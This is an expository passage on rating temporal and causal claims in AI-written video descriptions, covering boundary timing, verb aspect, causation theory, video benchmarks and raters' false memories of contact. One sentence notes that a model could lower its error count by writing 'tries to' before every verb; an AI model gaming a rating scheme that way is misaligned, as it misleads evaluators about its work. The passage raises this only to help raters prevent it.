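*HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) combined two timings in the same way for 59,454 kitchen actions averaging 2.0 seconds, but chose the two timings differently. Each worker timed a batch of ten actions, and the researchers ranked workers by their agreement with the others on the three actions where they agreed least. This favours workers who are reliable throughout the batch over those who happen to match the others on one action. If agreement on a batch fell below 0.3, new workers timed it, and batches that failed again went to manual annotation.

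A combined interval is useful for training a detector, but it hides how far apart the original timings were. An interval of 3.0–5.2 s could come from raters who disagreed about the start by a tenth of a second or by two seconds. A project that judges claims about time should therefore keep the individual timings and check what its annotation tool allows. EPIC-KITCHENS required every action to last at least half a second. Under that rule, an annotator could not have recorded the cat's push at its true length.

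Another option is to leave doubtful cases out of the score. The organisers of the THUMOS challenge, a series of action-recognition competitions, limited their timing task to 20 brief actions with fairly clear boundaries, such as a golf swing, and excluded repetitive ones such as cycling. As Idrees, Zamir and colleagues (2016) explain in *The THUMOS Challenge on Action Recognition for Videos "in the Wild"*, annotators could still mark an instance as "ambiguous" if it was only partly visible, incomplete or performed in a very unusual style. When scoring, the organisers ignored any detection that overlapped an ambiguous instance.

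Marking doubtful actions protects a competition from arbitrary results, but the same mark covers different problems. When an athlete is hidden behind a pillar, there is too little evidence to judge the action. An abandoned jump may be fully visible, but it can be unclear whether it still counts as a "jump". A rater of descriptions can often resolve the second problem by changing the verb, so it helps to record the reason for the mark.

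### A rule for disputed boundaries

A claim about time is true if it holds for every reasonable placement of the boundary, false if it holds for none, and indeterminate otherwise. Philosophers use the same idea, called supervaluationism, to handle vague words in general.

In an invented clip, a woman walks up to a closed door and opens it. One rater says that she begins opening it at 4.2 s, when she reaches for the handle. Another chooses 4.8 s, when the handle turns, and a third chooses 5.1 s, when the door starts to move. All three choices are defensible. The rule gives these labels:

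| Claim | Start at 4.2 s | Start at 4.8 s | Start at 5.1 s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She began opening the door after 4 s | Holds | Holds | Holds | True |
| She began before the phone rang at 4.5 s | Holds | Fails | Fails | Indeterminate |
| She began at 5 s, within 0.5 s | Fails | Holds | Holds | Indeterminate |
| She began at 5 s, within 1 s | Holds | Holds | Holds | True |
| She began at 7 s, within 1 s | Fails | Fails | Fails | False |

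The third and fourth rows differ only in the tolerance, the largest error the project accepts. The rule for claims of this kind can be written as a formula, where E is the earliest reasonable start, L is the latest, t is the time in the claim and τ is the tolerance.

True: L − τ ≤ t ≤ E + τ

False: t < E − τ or t > L + τ

Indeterminate: any other t

The formula treats every time between E and L as a reasonable start, because the three raters are only a sample of the people who might have timed the action. In the example, L − E is 0.9 seconds, so any time from 4.1 to 5.2 seconds is true with a tolerance of 1 second, but only times from 4.6 to 4.7 seconds are true with a tolerance of 0.5 seconds. If the tolerance is less than half the gap between E and L, no precise time can be true.

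In Charades, people's median error at the start of an action was 0.9 seconds, so a tolerance of that size would have rejected about half of the new timings. Their errors at the end were larger, which suggests a wider tolerance for claims about when an action stopped.

The rule depends on what counts as reasonable, and a single careless rater could make almost any claim indeterminate. Raters should therefore name the visible change they took as the boundary, such as "she reached for the handle", so that others can assess it. If someone puts the start at 1 s, when the woman enters the room, the others can reject that timing because walking into a room is not opening a door. But they should not reject a timing merely because it is unusual.

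A fixed convention would produce fewer indeterminate labels. Under the Rubicon phases, the woman starts opening the door when she reaches for the handle, so the raters would all aim for 4.2 s. But "at 5 s" in a model's description may refer to the moment the door moved, which is an ordinary use of the words. With a tolerance of 0.5 seconds, that claim would be false under the convention but indeterminate under the three-way rule. The convention is better for a detector trained on it, and the three-way rule is better for free descriptions, because their writers and readers have not learned the convention.

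### What sampled frames can show about a boundary

Sampled frames place the start of an action only between the last frame without it and the first frame with it. If a model receives one frame at 4 s, in which a woman's hands are at her sides, and the next at 6 s, in which a door is ajar, the opening began at some point in those two seconds.

A model that gives the midpoint, 5 s, can be wrong by up to half the sampling interval (Δ/2), while one that gives the time of the first frame showing the action can be wrong by almost the whole interval. Disagreement among raters adds to this error. A tolerance of Δ plus the time between the earliest and latest reasonable starts, here 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 s, covers every answer the frames allow.

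Such a wide tolerance makes sense if the label is meant to show whether the model read its frames correctly. But an answer that is almost three seconds out won't help a user find the moment in the video, so if the label is meant to show whether users can rely on the stated time, the project can keep the narrow tolerance and expect the model to give a range. "She began opening the door between 4 and 6 s" is true for all three raters' timings, and the frames support it.

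An action's length is even less certain than its start or end, because it depends on both. If an action is continuous and appears in *n* consecutive frames spaced Δ apart, it lasted at least (*n* − 1)Δ and less than (*n* + 1)Δ. With frames two seconds apart, an action that appears in only one frame could have lasted an instant or almost four seconds. At that spacing, the average action in HD-EPIC would usually appear in only one frame, so a claim about its length would be little more than a guess.

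Sampling more frames near an action's boundary helps to locate it. For long videos, Xu and colleagues first prompt the model for a rough time range, extend it by one sampling interval on each side, and run the model again on denser frames from that stretch. They extend the range because the true start may lie just before the first frame in which the model detected the action. The method cannot recover an action that appears in none of the first set of frames.

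### "Was opening the door" and "opened the door"

An action can start without reaching its result. If a clip ends with a woman's hand on a door handle and the door just beginning to move, she "was opening the door", but it does not follow that she "opened the door". Whether "was doing" implies "did" depends on the verb and the words around it.

Linguists often use four classes that the philosopher Zeno Vendler described in 1957.

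| Class | Examples | Does it have a built-in endpoint? | Does "was doing" imply "did"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Know, own | No | These verbs rarely take the "-ing" form |
| Activity | Run, push a cart | No | Yes |
| Accomplishment | Build a house, open a door | Yes, at the end of a process | No |
| Achievement | Arrive, break | Yes, reached in an instant | No |

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the contrast between the two middle classes in logical notation, where PROG stands for the "-ing" form, ⊨ for "implies" and ⊭ for "does not imply":

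PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a house) ⊭ build a house

Someone who was running has run, because any part of a run is itself a run. Building a house is different, because doing part of the work does not amount to having built one. "Was building a house" can therefore be true when no house ever results, even though it seems to take its meaning from "build a house", which includes a finished house. This puzzle is called the "imperfective paradox", a name that *CoRE* (2025), a study of how language models reason about the outcomes of everyday events, traces to the linguist David Dowty in 1977.

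The class depends on the whole phrase, not just the verb. "Ran" has no built-in endpoint, but "ran two miles" does. A common test is whether the phrase sounds more natural with "for an hour", as in "ran for an hour", or with "in an hour", as in "built a shed in an hour", which indicates an endpoint. In the running example, "the cat was pushing the cup" implies "the cat pushed the cup" but not "the cat pushed the cup off the table".

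Raters may disagree about whether a phrase describes an action with an endpoint. In *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025), annotators judged this for 157 action descriptions shown out of context. Agreement was fairly good (Fleiss' kappa = 0.67), but there were still a noticeable number of disagreements. It may be easier to ask raters what would have to be visible for the action to count as finished.

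The endpoint can be vague too. A door that has moved two centimetres is no longer shut, but many people would not yet say that someone had opened it. Under the same three-way rule, "She opened the door" is true if the door ends up open by every reasonable standard, and indeterminate if it stops at a crack that only some people would count as open.

Readers often assume a result that the words do not state. They tend to expect that a shirt someone washed came clean, although "she washed the shirt, but the stain is still there" is not a contradiction. The assumption is weaker for verbs such as "hunt" and "seek", where success is less certain. A rater who assumes that washing succeeds may accept "she washed the shirt clean" after seeing only the washing. If the clip shows the stain afterwards, "she washed the shirt" is true but can mislead, so "she washed the shirt, but the stain remained" is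 better.

### Rules for "tries to", "is doing" and "did"

These rules apply to actions with a built-in endpoint, as judged from the complete clip.

| Wording | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She tries to open the door" | She acts on the door in a way that would normally open it, whether or not it opens | She does nothing of the kind | Her movement fits another purpose, such as leaning on the door |
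| "She is opening the door" | The process is under way by every reasonable starting point | It never gets under way | It is under way by some starting points only |
| "She opened the door" | Her action takes the door from shut to open | She stops with the door still shut | The clip ends too early to show the result, or people disagree about whether the door counts as open |

Video descriptions mostly use the simple present, as in "a woman opens the door". Readers normally take this to report the whole action, so raters should treat "opens" like "opened". If the clip stops while the door is moving, changing the verb to "is opening" or "starts to open" usually makes the description accurate.

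If a woman pulls at a locked door and gives up, "she tried to open the door" is true and "she opened the door" is false. "She was opening the door" is harder to judge. A rater who counts reaching for the handle as the start of the action might accept it, but most readers would object that the door was never going to open.

"Tries to" also has a drawback, because it usually suggests failure, or at least difficulty. "She tries to open the door" is an odd description of someone who opens it easily, though not strictly a false one. If raters mark only false claims, a model could lower its error count by writing "tries to" before every verb, which would make its descriptions less informative. Raters can prevent this by separately recording when the clip supported a stronger verb.

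A project may need to record only whether the person achieved their goal. *CoRE* treats "Sam slept well" and "Sam was sleeping well" alike because it is concerned with whether Sam got the night's sleep he had planned. That suits a study of goals in written stories, but readers of video descriptions need the distinction between "opened" and "was opening" to know whether a door ended up open.

With sampled frames, a finished action can be easier to establish than an unfinished one. If a woman stands beside a shut door in one frame and an open door in the next, the door has opened, though someone on the other side could have opened it. Establishing that the door "was opening" usually takes two frames from the movement. If the woman tries the handle and lets go between two frames, both frames show only a woman beside a closed door.

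If the last sampled frame shows a woman's hand on a door handle, a model may report that she opens the door, because that is what usually happens next. A rater working from the frames should accept "she reaches for the door" or "she has her hand on the handle", and mark "she opens the door" as not established.

### Testing whether models make the distinction

Loginova and Ortega Loguinova built Perfect Times, a test about finished and ongoing actions. It has 3,739 multiple-choice questions in English, Italian, Russian and Japanese, based on 400 clips from Charades. One question is "What did the person in the video do after tidying up the table?", and the correct answer is "The person put the food somewhere". Each question has three wrong options. One gives the correct action in the opposite verb form, such as "was putting" instead of "put". Another gives a different action from the same clip,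 also in the opposite form, and the third gives an action that isn't in the clip.

People answered 93.4 per cent of the questions correctly, while none of the models reached 50 per cent. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

The design also limits what the test can show about any model. Two of the four options are in the finished form and two in the ongoing form, and the wording of the question indicates which form is right. Someone who never watched the video could use grammar to rule out two options and guess between the others, scoring about 50 per cent. The models scored lower, which suggests they have trouble matching verb forms as well as seeing what happened. The high human score partly results from the same clue, and Loginova and Ortega Loguinova acknowledge that the correct answer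 is easy to predict intuitively.

The test does not check whether a model notices that an action was left unfinished. Annotators used the action's description, not the clip, to decide whether the action had an endpoint. "Opened the door" therefore counts as a finished action in every clip with that label, even if the person stopped halfway. The questions also don't include attempts.

A more direct test would use pairs of clips that begin the same way. In one, the woman opens the door, and in the other, she pulls at it and gives up. The model would describe both without answer options, and raters would check whether it wrote "opens" only for the first. The frames would have to show the door after she lets go. Otherwise, it would again be unclear whether the model failed to notice the outcome or never received the frames that showed it.

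## Judging claims that one event caused another

"She opened the door" means that the woman did something, that the door opened, and that her action caused it to open. If someone on the other side pushed the door just as she pulled the handle, the first two parts would be true, but the third would be doubtful. Raters therefore need to judge whether one event caused another separately from whether each event happened.

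### What a causal sentence can assert

| Claim | In the example of the cat and the cup | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The cat moved its paw, and then the cup fell | Both events, in that order |
| Contact | The paw touched the cup | A view of the two meeting |
| Dependence | The cup would not have fallen without the push | Evidence against other causes |
| Reason | The cat pushed the cup to get attention | Evidence of what the cat wanted |

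One sentence can make all four claims, even though some can be true without the others. A paw can touch a cup too lightly to move it, and a noise can wake someone without any contact. A cat that knocks a cup over while stretching causes the fall but has no reason for it.

Claims about people's reasons go furthest beyond what a camera records. In *Causal language about social interactions*, Teo, Bergey and Gerstenberg point out that models of how people use causal words have mostly covered physical events, such as colliding billiard balls, and ignored the beliefs and preferences behind human actions. A rater can look for outward signs of those beliefs and preferences, such as where a person looks, what they say and what they do next. If a woman runs towards a bus and throws up her hands when it leaves, there is good evidence for "she ran to catch the bus", whereas a video that shows only a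 man walking out of a room supports hardly any claim about why he left.

### Verbs that contain a cause

Many causal claims do not include the word "because". "The dog startled the baby" means that the dog did something, the baby reacted, and the first event caused the second. "Knocks over", "wakes" and "makes her laugh" work the same way. "Hit" does not imply an effect, because someone can hit a fence without changing it. A rater can test a verb by asking whether the sentence implies that the action made something change.

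Speakers choose between a single verb, such as "broke", and a longer phrase, such as "caused to break", partly based on how direct the cause was. In *Cause and burn in development*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues borrow an example in which Sara opens a window, a breeze blows through and a door opens. It seems right to say that Sara caused the door to open, but the breeze opened it.

*How children map causal verbs to different causes across development* (2025), the published version of the study by Rose and colleagues, reports tests on 691 children and 150 adults. In one story, Andy hits Suzy with his bike, and Suzy falls into a fence, which breaks. Even four-year-olds tended to say that Andy "caused" the fence to break but Suzy "broke" it. The researchers suggest that "caused to break" can describe any kind of breaking, but that listeners expect a speaker to use the shorter "broke" if the cause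 was direct. The longer phrase therefore suggests an indirect cause.

It is less clear which kind of cause "made" describes. *What Language Might Tell Us About the Perception of Cause* reports that many linguists think it suits both direct and indirect causes, but the children said that Suzy, the direct cause, "made" the fence break. Raters can reasonably accept "made" for either kind of cause.

If a dog runs into a chair and the chair knocks a cup off a table, "the dog caused the cup to fall" is accurate, but "the dog knocked the cup off the table" is questionable. Raters therefore need a convention for whether verbs like "knocked" can describe indirect causes.

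### A procedure for raters

1. Find the word or phrase that asserts a cause.
2. Rewrite the sentence as two claims. The sequence claim only reports the events in order, and the causal claim says that one produced the other.
3. Label the sequence claim, using the rules for order and for finished actions. If either event did not happen, the causal claim is false.
4. List what else could have produced the second event. Consider other things in view, things off camera, events before the clip began and coincidence.
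5. Cross out the alternatives that the clip rules out. The causal claim is true if no serious alternative remains, false if the clip shows that something else was responsible, and indeterminate otherwise.
6. If the causal claim is indeterminate, suggest the sequence claim as a replacement.

An alternative cause is serious if the clip contains evidence for it or if it is common in that kind of situation. A magnet under the table could move a metal cup, but a rater who counted such possibilities would never accept any causal claim.

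For "the cat pushed the cup off the table", the sequence claim could be "the cat stood beside the cup, and then the cup fell". The sequence claim is true in every version of the example, but the label for the causal claim depends on the evidence.

| Evidence | Serious alternatives left open | "The cat pushed it" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete clip, with the paw in view | None | True |
| Complete clip, with the cat's body hiding the paw | A knock from the tail, a jolt to the table | Indeterminate |
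| Complete clip of a ball hitting the cup | None; the ball did it | False |
| The six sampled frames | A ball, a jolt, a person | Not established |

The wording of the claim affects the list of alternatives. If the claim were "the cat knocked the cup off the table", a blow from the tail would make it true, so the jolt would be the only alternative left in the second row.

### When the complete clip leaves the cause open

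In another invented clip, this time with sound, a dog barks at 3.0 s and a baby on a rug starts to cry at 3.8 s. A model writes, "The dog made the baby cry." The order is right, but the baby may have been hungry, or a parent may have just walked away behind the camera. A stranger in the doorway, out of view, may have set off both the dog and the baby.

Different footage might settle what made the baby cry. If the baby flinched at the bark and turned to look at the dog, hunger would be a much less likely explanation. Coincidence would also be much less likely if the baby calmed down and then cried again after each of three more barks.

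Without such evidence, the rater should mark the causal claim as indeterminate and suggest "The dog barked, and the baby started crying about a second later." Many readers will still infer that the bark was the cause, but that doesn't make the sentence false, since it reports only the order of events. Descriptions may become dull and less useful if raters remove every likely cause. "The baby started crying, apparently startled by the bark" keeps the likely cause and marks it as an inference.

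When a model receives only frames, even the order of events is uncertain, because a still of a dog with its mouth open does not show that the dog barked.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The dependence claim comes from a theory that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets it out, an event *e* causally depends on a separate event *c* if both occurred and this is true:

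If *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

Evaluating the statement means keeping everything up to just before *c* as it was, removing *c*, and working out what would have followed. Suppose a stranger in the doorway did set off both the dog and the baby. Without the bark, the stranger still appears and the baby still cries, so the bark was not the cause. Lewis's method rules out reasoning backward that if the dog had not barked, there could have been no stranger, and so the baby would not have cried.

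Ordinary speakers seem to reason in a similar way. *Cause and Burn* describes an experiment in which a Professor Smith takes a pen and someone else then has none to write down an important message. People's agreement that he "caused the problem" depended on whether they thought things would have gone differently if he had not taken the pen.

Babies do not cry at every bark, and this one might have cried a minute later anyway. Lewis handled such cases by asking whether the second event would have been much less likely without the first. The bark can therefore be a cause even if it did not make the crying certain.

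Back-up causes are a greater problem for the theory. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw plainly broke the bottle, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would otherwise have broken it. Similarly, if the cat pushes the cup off the table at 6.2 s and a ball rolls through the empty spot at 7 s, the cup would have fallen even without the cat.

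Lewis tried several repairs. He first defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. That works if the back-up has already withdrawn, as when a second assassin lowers his gun on seeing the first one fire. It fails for the bottle, because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits. Another option is to treat a shattering at a slightly different time as a different event, so that the actual shattering depended on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected this because it creates too many causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, for example, dinner becomes a cause of the death.

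A more useful repair for raters is to imagine the same process without the back-up. If the ball had not been there, the push would have led to the fall in the same way, and the fall would have depended on the push. Lewis was not satisfied with this test. If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, the soldiers obey the major, but the test also counts the sergeant's shout as a cause because it would have had the same effect on its own. In his last theory, from 2000, the test is instead whether small changes to the cause would have changed when or how the effect happened. Critics object that December rain can delay a forest fire from January to February without being a cause of the fire.

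The videos that models usually describe rarely show two officers giving orders at once, so raters can ignore the ball, which is the back-up cause, and ask what would have happened without the push. But they need to see that the push reached the cup before the ball did, which frames at 6 s and 8 s would not show.

Failures to act cause a different kind of disagreement. If a gardener does not water someone's flowers and they die, most people count the gardener's failure as a cause. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but few people would call her failure a cause. The judgment seems to depend partly on what each person was supposed to do. Two raters could therefore watch the same clip and disagree about whether "the toddler fell because her father wasn't watching" is accurate. A description can avoid this dispute by saying "the toddler fell while her father was looking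 at his phone".

### Seeing one thing make another move

People who see a paw hit a cup don't usually consider other explanations for the cup's movement. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed in 1946 that even simple moving shapes can give an impression of causation. In his "launching" display, a black square slides up to a red square and stops, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Observers report that the black square made the red one move by bumping into it, although both are only shapes in an animation. An impression of causation alone therefore cannot prove that one event caused another.

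The impression of causation also depends on timing. White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, showed 50 people versions of the display with a pause between the contact and the red square moving away. They rated how well each of three descriptions matched what they saw, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

| Pause | The black square made the red one move | It did, but the red square "stuck" briefly first | The red square moved independently |
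|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.54 | 1.84 | 1.10 |
| 50 ms | 7.52 | 4.00 | 1.70 |
| 100 ms | 5.16 | 7.20 | 1.90 |
| 150 ms | 5.14 | 8.24 | 2.22 |
| 200 ms | 4.70 | 8.10 | 2.70 |

Michotte reported that the launching impression disappeared once the pause reached 154 ms. In White's experiment, it weakened quickly as the pause increased to about 80 ms, then stayed near the middle of the scale. Even at 200 ms, people preferred a causal description to one of independent movement. White suggests that some of them may have reported what they thought must have happened instead of what they saw.

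In an earlier experiment that White describes, people gave a display with a 250 ms pause an average causal rating above 60 on a 101-point scale when they saw it first, but rated it below the midpoint after seeing a launch without a pause. In another, six of the twelve people who saw a display with a 1.25-second pause before any other display described it in terms of physical causation. A rater's judgement of a borderline clip may likewise depend on the clips that came before it, so rating projects should vary the order of clips between raters.

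Frames a second apart cannot show differences of this size. A 100 ms pause has only a one-in-ten chance of containing a sampled frame, and a single frame of two touching squares is consistent with both an immediate and a delayed launch. Proving that there was a pause requires two frames from within it, and guaranteeing two in 100 ms requires 20 frames per second. In Michotte's display, someone could calculate the pause from the squares' positions because the squares move at a constant speed, but cats and cups don't move that way. Sparse frames can also miss that the red square started moving before the black one arrived, which would rule out a push.

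An ordinary clip at 30 frames per second has a frame every 33 ms. That was the shortest pause at which White's participants gave clearly lower launching ratings, so a rater with the clip can see roughly the timing that affects these judgments. Raters can still make mistakes, partly because people sometimes remember a contact that the clip only implied.

### How often models assert causes that are not there

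*VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand how events in a video are related, using 574 clips from the *Mr. Bean* television series and films, most one to two minutes long. Mr. Bean behaves oddly but for reasons the scene explains, so a model that relies on what people usually do will often be wrong. In one clip, he takes the flowers out of a vase and puts meat into it.

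The benchmark covers causal relations, temporal relations and "subevents", in which one event is part of another. It tests them through three tasks:

- *Relation classification.* The model receives two events and chooses how they are related. For causal pairs, the options are that A caused B, that B caused A, or neither.
- *Question answering.* The model chooses among seven answers to a question such as why the person did something. Four wrong answers are designed to be tempting, two of them to someone who knows only the question and two to someone who has also seen the video. The last two options decline to answer.
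- *Counterfactual question answering.* The researchers pair the question with a clip in which the event never happens, so the model should decline.

One person labelled each example and a second reviewed the label. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded examples on which they could not reach consensus. For relation classification, they corrected 154 of 5,742 labels and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which measures agreement beyond chance. That is high, but independent labelling would probably have produced more disagreement, because the second person was checking an existing label.

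| Task | People | Gemini-3-Pro | ChatGPT-4o | Qwen-VL-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs | 86.9% | 30.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Causal questions | 94.9% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 28.9% |
| Questions about an absent event | 96.8% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 67.6% |

Of the 1,511 pairs scored for causation, 1,238 had no causal relation, so answering "neither" every time would score 82 per cent, only five points below people. The models scored far lower because they often asserted causes where there were none. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro on a random sample of 200 examples of each type. If that sample had the same proportion of causally unrelated pairs as the full set, the model must have called at least 63 per cent of them causal. When the smaller Qwen-VL-2.5-7B asserted a cause, it was right 9.7 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had picked pairs and the direction of causation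 at random.

Newer models may do better. Missing frames could explain some of the errors, since several of the smaller models received only eight frames per clip, or roughly one every 7 to 15 seconds. But if the frames don't show an event, they give no grounds for claiming that the event caused something. The answer format may have encouraged such claims, because the causal options did not include "the video does not show this". The option "neither" also did not distinguish pairs of events that are clearly unrelated from pairs whose relation the clip leaves unclear.

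Zhang and colleagues think the models pay too little attention to what happens around the key events. In the example they examined, Qwen-VL-2.5-7B's attention was concentrated on the early frames. Shifting it towards the frames around the key events raised the model's accuracy on causal pairs only from 14.9 to 15.2 per cent, and made it worse at declining to answer questions about events absent from the video.

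### What counts as a cause in a dataset

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MECD+*, asked a similar question about longer videos. They divided 1,438 videos into 4 to 11 events each, and the task was to decide which earlier events had caused the last one. Their definition of a cause comes from Granger causality, a statistical method in which an earlier event counts as a cause if knowing about it helps to predict the later one.

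That definition is too broad, so Chen and colleagues exclude events that only help to predict a later event and events that are only preconditions for it. For example, a cook often adds oil before vegetables, but adding the oil does not cause the cook to add the vegetables. Similarly, a dog has to enter a room before it can run towards a camera there, but entering the room does not cause it to run.

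Lewis's test gives the same answer for the cook but not for the dog. If the cook had forgotten the oil, the vegetables would probably have gone into the pan anyway, because both steps follow from the recipe. If the dog had stayed outside, it would not have run towards the camera, so its entrance was a cause under the test. *VERHallu* also appears to count a precondition as a cause, since it describes the link between emptying the vase and putting the meat in it as causal. The two datasets could therefore give the same pair of events opposite labels.

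A rating project has to choose one rule and write it down. A description can avoid that choice by using a weaker word than "caused", a distinction people already make in everyday language. For example, "Emptying the vase made room for the meat" is accurate under either rule. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) models how people choose between "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference" by simulating what would have happened otherwise.

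GPT-4 drafted the causal links in *MECD+*, five people corrected them, and a majority vote decided the final labels. The five people's labels had a correlation of 0.93, though they probably agreed more because they started from the same draft. Ten volunteers who then did the task matched the final labels 87.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o matched them 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for always answering "not causal".

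The volunteers matched 83.5 per cent of the labels using only written descriptions of the events, almost as many as when they had the video. Much of the task can evidently be done from general knowledge about which kinds of events cause which. Testing that knowledge is reasonable, but it differs from checking whether a particular clip shows a particular cause. Someone who reads that a dog barked and a baby cried will probably link the two, even if something off camera made the baby cry.

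Chen and colleagues also collected 100 examples in which no event caused any other. Some contained events that often occur together, and others contained events that were only preconditions for others. GPT-4o's accuracy on these examples was 60.4 per cent, about ten points lower than on the unrelated events in the main test. In one example, it treated several unrelated cooking steps as causes. Most of the models built for video lost less accuracy, and one improved slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra visual information.

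Neither dataset shows what a model does when a clip leaves the cause unclear, because the final labels record only whether there is a causal link. In *Dr.V*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat mistaken explanations as a separate level of hallucination, above errors of perception and timing, but they removed ambiguous questions and videos with too little information for a definite answer. This makes scores easier to interpret but removes cases like the dog and the baby. Researchers who want to measure unsupported causal claims should keep those clips and accept "the video does not show why" as a correct answer.

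## Checking that raters saw what they report

Whether "the cat pushed the cup" is true or indeterminate can depend on whether the clip shows the paw touching the cup. Raters can get this wrong without noticing. If the later part of a video implies contact, people often remember seeing it even when the video left it out, which psychologists call event completion. So even a rater who has watched the complete clip is not a perfect reference.

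### Remembering a contact that the video left out

In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed 58 people six videos, each about 30 seconds long, of someone launching an object, for example by kicking a ball or firing a slingshot. Each person saw three complete videos and three that lacked the moment of contact or release. The missing part averaged 11 frames, or just under 0.4 seconds, and cuts between shots hid the gap.

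The videos came in three versions, and each person saw only one kind. In the causal version, the object flew away after the launch. In the unrelated version, the video switched to something else in the same scene, such as a person walking. The scrambled version played the causal version's segments in reverse order.

After each video, people looked at 10 to 12 stills and said whether each one had appeared in it. One still showed the contact, several came from elsewhere in the video, and others had a detail changed, such as the person's clothes. Strickland and Keil then repeated the experiment with five new videos. The table shows how often people said they had seen the contact in videos that left it out.

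| Version | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 74% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 51% | 28% |
| Scrambled | 47% | 27% |

People who saw the causal version accepted the altered stills no more often than the others did, so they were not simply readier to say yes. They falsely recognised the still of the contact about 80 per cent of the time even when it came first, about a second after the video ended, which left little time to forget. The other two versions also produced many false reports, so remembering a contact is weak evidence on its own that the video showed it.

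These people were wrong about what they had seen, but not necessarily about what had happened. If a player swings a foot at a ball and the ball flies off, the player almost certainly kicked it, so a rater who falsely remembers seeing the kick will still choose the right label. The rater will choose the wrong label when something else could have caused the outcome. If the cat's body hides its paw, for example, a rater who remembers the paw touching the cup will mark "the cat pushed it" as true, although the clip doesn't establish the cause.

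Raters can miss the crucial moment even in ordinary clips, which rarely have frames deleted there. An object may block the view, an edited video may cut away, or the rater may blink or glance at the rating form. If the rater then fills in a likely event, the error tends to favour the model, which may have guessed the same event. A second rater may fill it in too, so agreement between raters does not rule out the error.

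### What makes people fill in the gap

People can report seeing a moment that a video left out, even when the kind of event is unfamiliar. In *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020) showed 206 people unfamiliar animations, such as a bar hitting a ball towards some cylinders. When the video left out the contact, people falsely reported seeing it 71 per cent of the time if the ending implied it and 38 per cent if the ending was unrelated. A third group saw the contact followed by an unrelated ending and correctly reported it 82 per cent of the time, not much above the 71 per cent who reported it falsely.

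The causal endings showed both the ball in flight and its effect, such as a cylinder falling over. A second experiment, with 272 people, separated the two. The table shows how often people reported the missing contact.

| Ending | Ball visible in flight | Ball not visible |
|---|---|---|
| A cylinder falls over, as if the ball had hit it | 63% | 36% |
| The cylinders move up and down by themselves | 67% | 40% |

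People filled in the contact when they saw the ball in flight, but not when they saw only its effect. If this also holds for the cat, a rater who watches the cup slide off the table is more likely to remember a push than one who sees only the broken pieces.

A third experiment used videos of real people in which the object sometimes changed after the cut, so that a thrown dart became a ball of paper. Most people noticed the change, but it had no detectable effect on how often they reported seeing the missing release. When the object reappeared about a second too far along its path, false reports fell from 78 to 68 per cent. A continuous path therefore seems to matter more than the object's appearance, although breaking the path prevented only a small share of the errors.

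Boger and Strickland (2025), in *Object persistence explains event completion*, argue that neither causality nor continuity is necessary for event completion. Their two-second animations showed a ball on a football pitch and then a goal, but in some the ball was missing from one half of the animation. People then chose which of two frames they had seen, one with the ball and one without. They wrongly chose the frame with the ball more often if the ball had appeared in the other half. The increase ranged from 12.5 to 35 percentage points over seven experiments. The effect persisted when the ball jumped about, when the video ran backwards and when a wall blocked the ball's path. In an eighth experiment, it disappeared when the frame showed a different object from the one in the video.

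Boger and Strickland conclude that people keep an object in mind throughout an event once they have seen it. But they asked whether an object was present, not whether it touched anything, so seeing an object's path may still affect whether people report contact. Their results do give raters a reason to check claims that something was present the whole time, such as "the dog was in the room throughout".

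### Why attention and expertise are not enough

Professional experience does not seem to prevent event completion. Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing the unseen?*, showed clips from a real football match to students with no interest in football, amateur players and referees of international matches. The researchers had removed between one and four frames around the moment a player kicked or threw the ball. The players and referees remembered other pictures from the clips better than the students did. But when the next shot showed the ball in flight, all three groups tended to report the missing contact, and overall they did so about as often as they reported contacts the clips had shown.

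Warning people does not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Brockhoff and colleagues told students that half the clips would lack the contact, and asked after each clip whether they had seen it. They measured performance with d′, a measure of how well someone can tell two cases apart, regardless of their general readiness to say yes, where 0 means no ability. The students averaged 2.75 when an unrelated scene followed and 1.44 when a causal one did. For someone with no bias towards either answer, those scores correspond to about 92 and 76 per cent correct.

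Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, used the same kind of warning with 64 students and removed 160 milliseconds from the incomplete clips. The students pressed a key as soon as they saw the contact and, after the clip, rated how sure they were that they had seen it. A causal ending led to more false reports with both methods. The students were not especially unsure of these reports, so asking raters how confident they are may not reveal false reports.

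Viewers might fill in a missing contact by predicting it from the run-up and mistaking the prediction for something they saw, or by inferring it afterward from the outcome. Papenmeier and colleagues replaced the ending with a white screen in half the trials. If viewers were predicting the contact, they should still have reported seeing it, because the run-up had not changed. Instead, they detected missing contacts about as well with the white screen as with an unrelated ending, which suggests that they infer the contact from the outcome.

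The question is not completely settled. Papenmeier and colleagues note that their warning may have made people less inclined to predict a contact. *How does it end?* (2024), a later study of event completion, says that the roles of prediction and backward inference are still not fully understood.

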